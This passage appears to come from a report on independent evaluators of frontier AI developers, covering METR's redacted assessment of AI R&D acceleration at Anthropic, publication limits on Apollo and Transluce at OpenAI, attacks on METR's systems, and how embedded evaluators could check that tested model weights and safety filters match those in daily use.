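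The public also has to take more on trust, because it sees the evaluators' conclusions but often not the evidence. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, METR assessed how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR said it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. For this assessment it could redact anything non-public, a broader right than the narrow categories in its October announcement allowed. METR listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly how much is missing.

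OpenAI also restricts which findings the auditors can publish. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish its results on such models. Its full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain the limits of Apollo's work an essential part of the agreement.

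Evaluators with inside knowledge can become targets. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models, and that in May attackers had probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

Embedded evaluators could also make double-blind tests more useful. A commitment shows which weights entered the enclave, but the developer may serve its users different ones. An evaluator with access to the company's systems could compare the tested weights, hidden instructions and safety filters with those in daily use. They could also check models that only employees use, which no customer can challenge. METR's staff at Anthropic may have enough access to make these checks. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI covers selected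 tests and records, so Transluce would probably have to ask for more access.

Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. As Anthropic describes the pledge, either a short visit with heavy redactions or access like METR's could meet it. OpenAI already presents its November pilots as meeting its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz considers that plausible.
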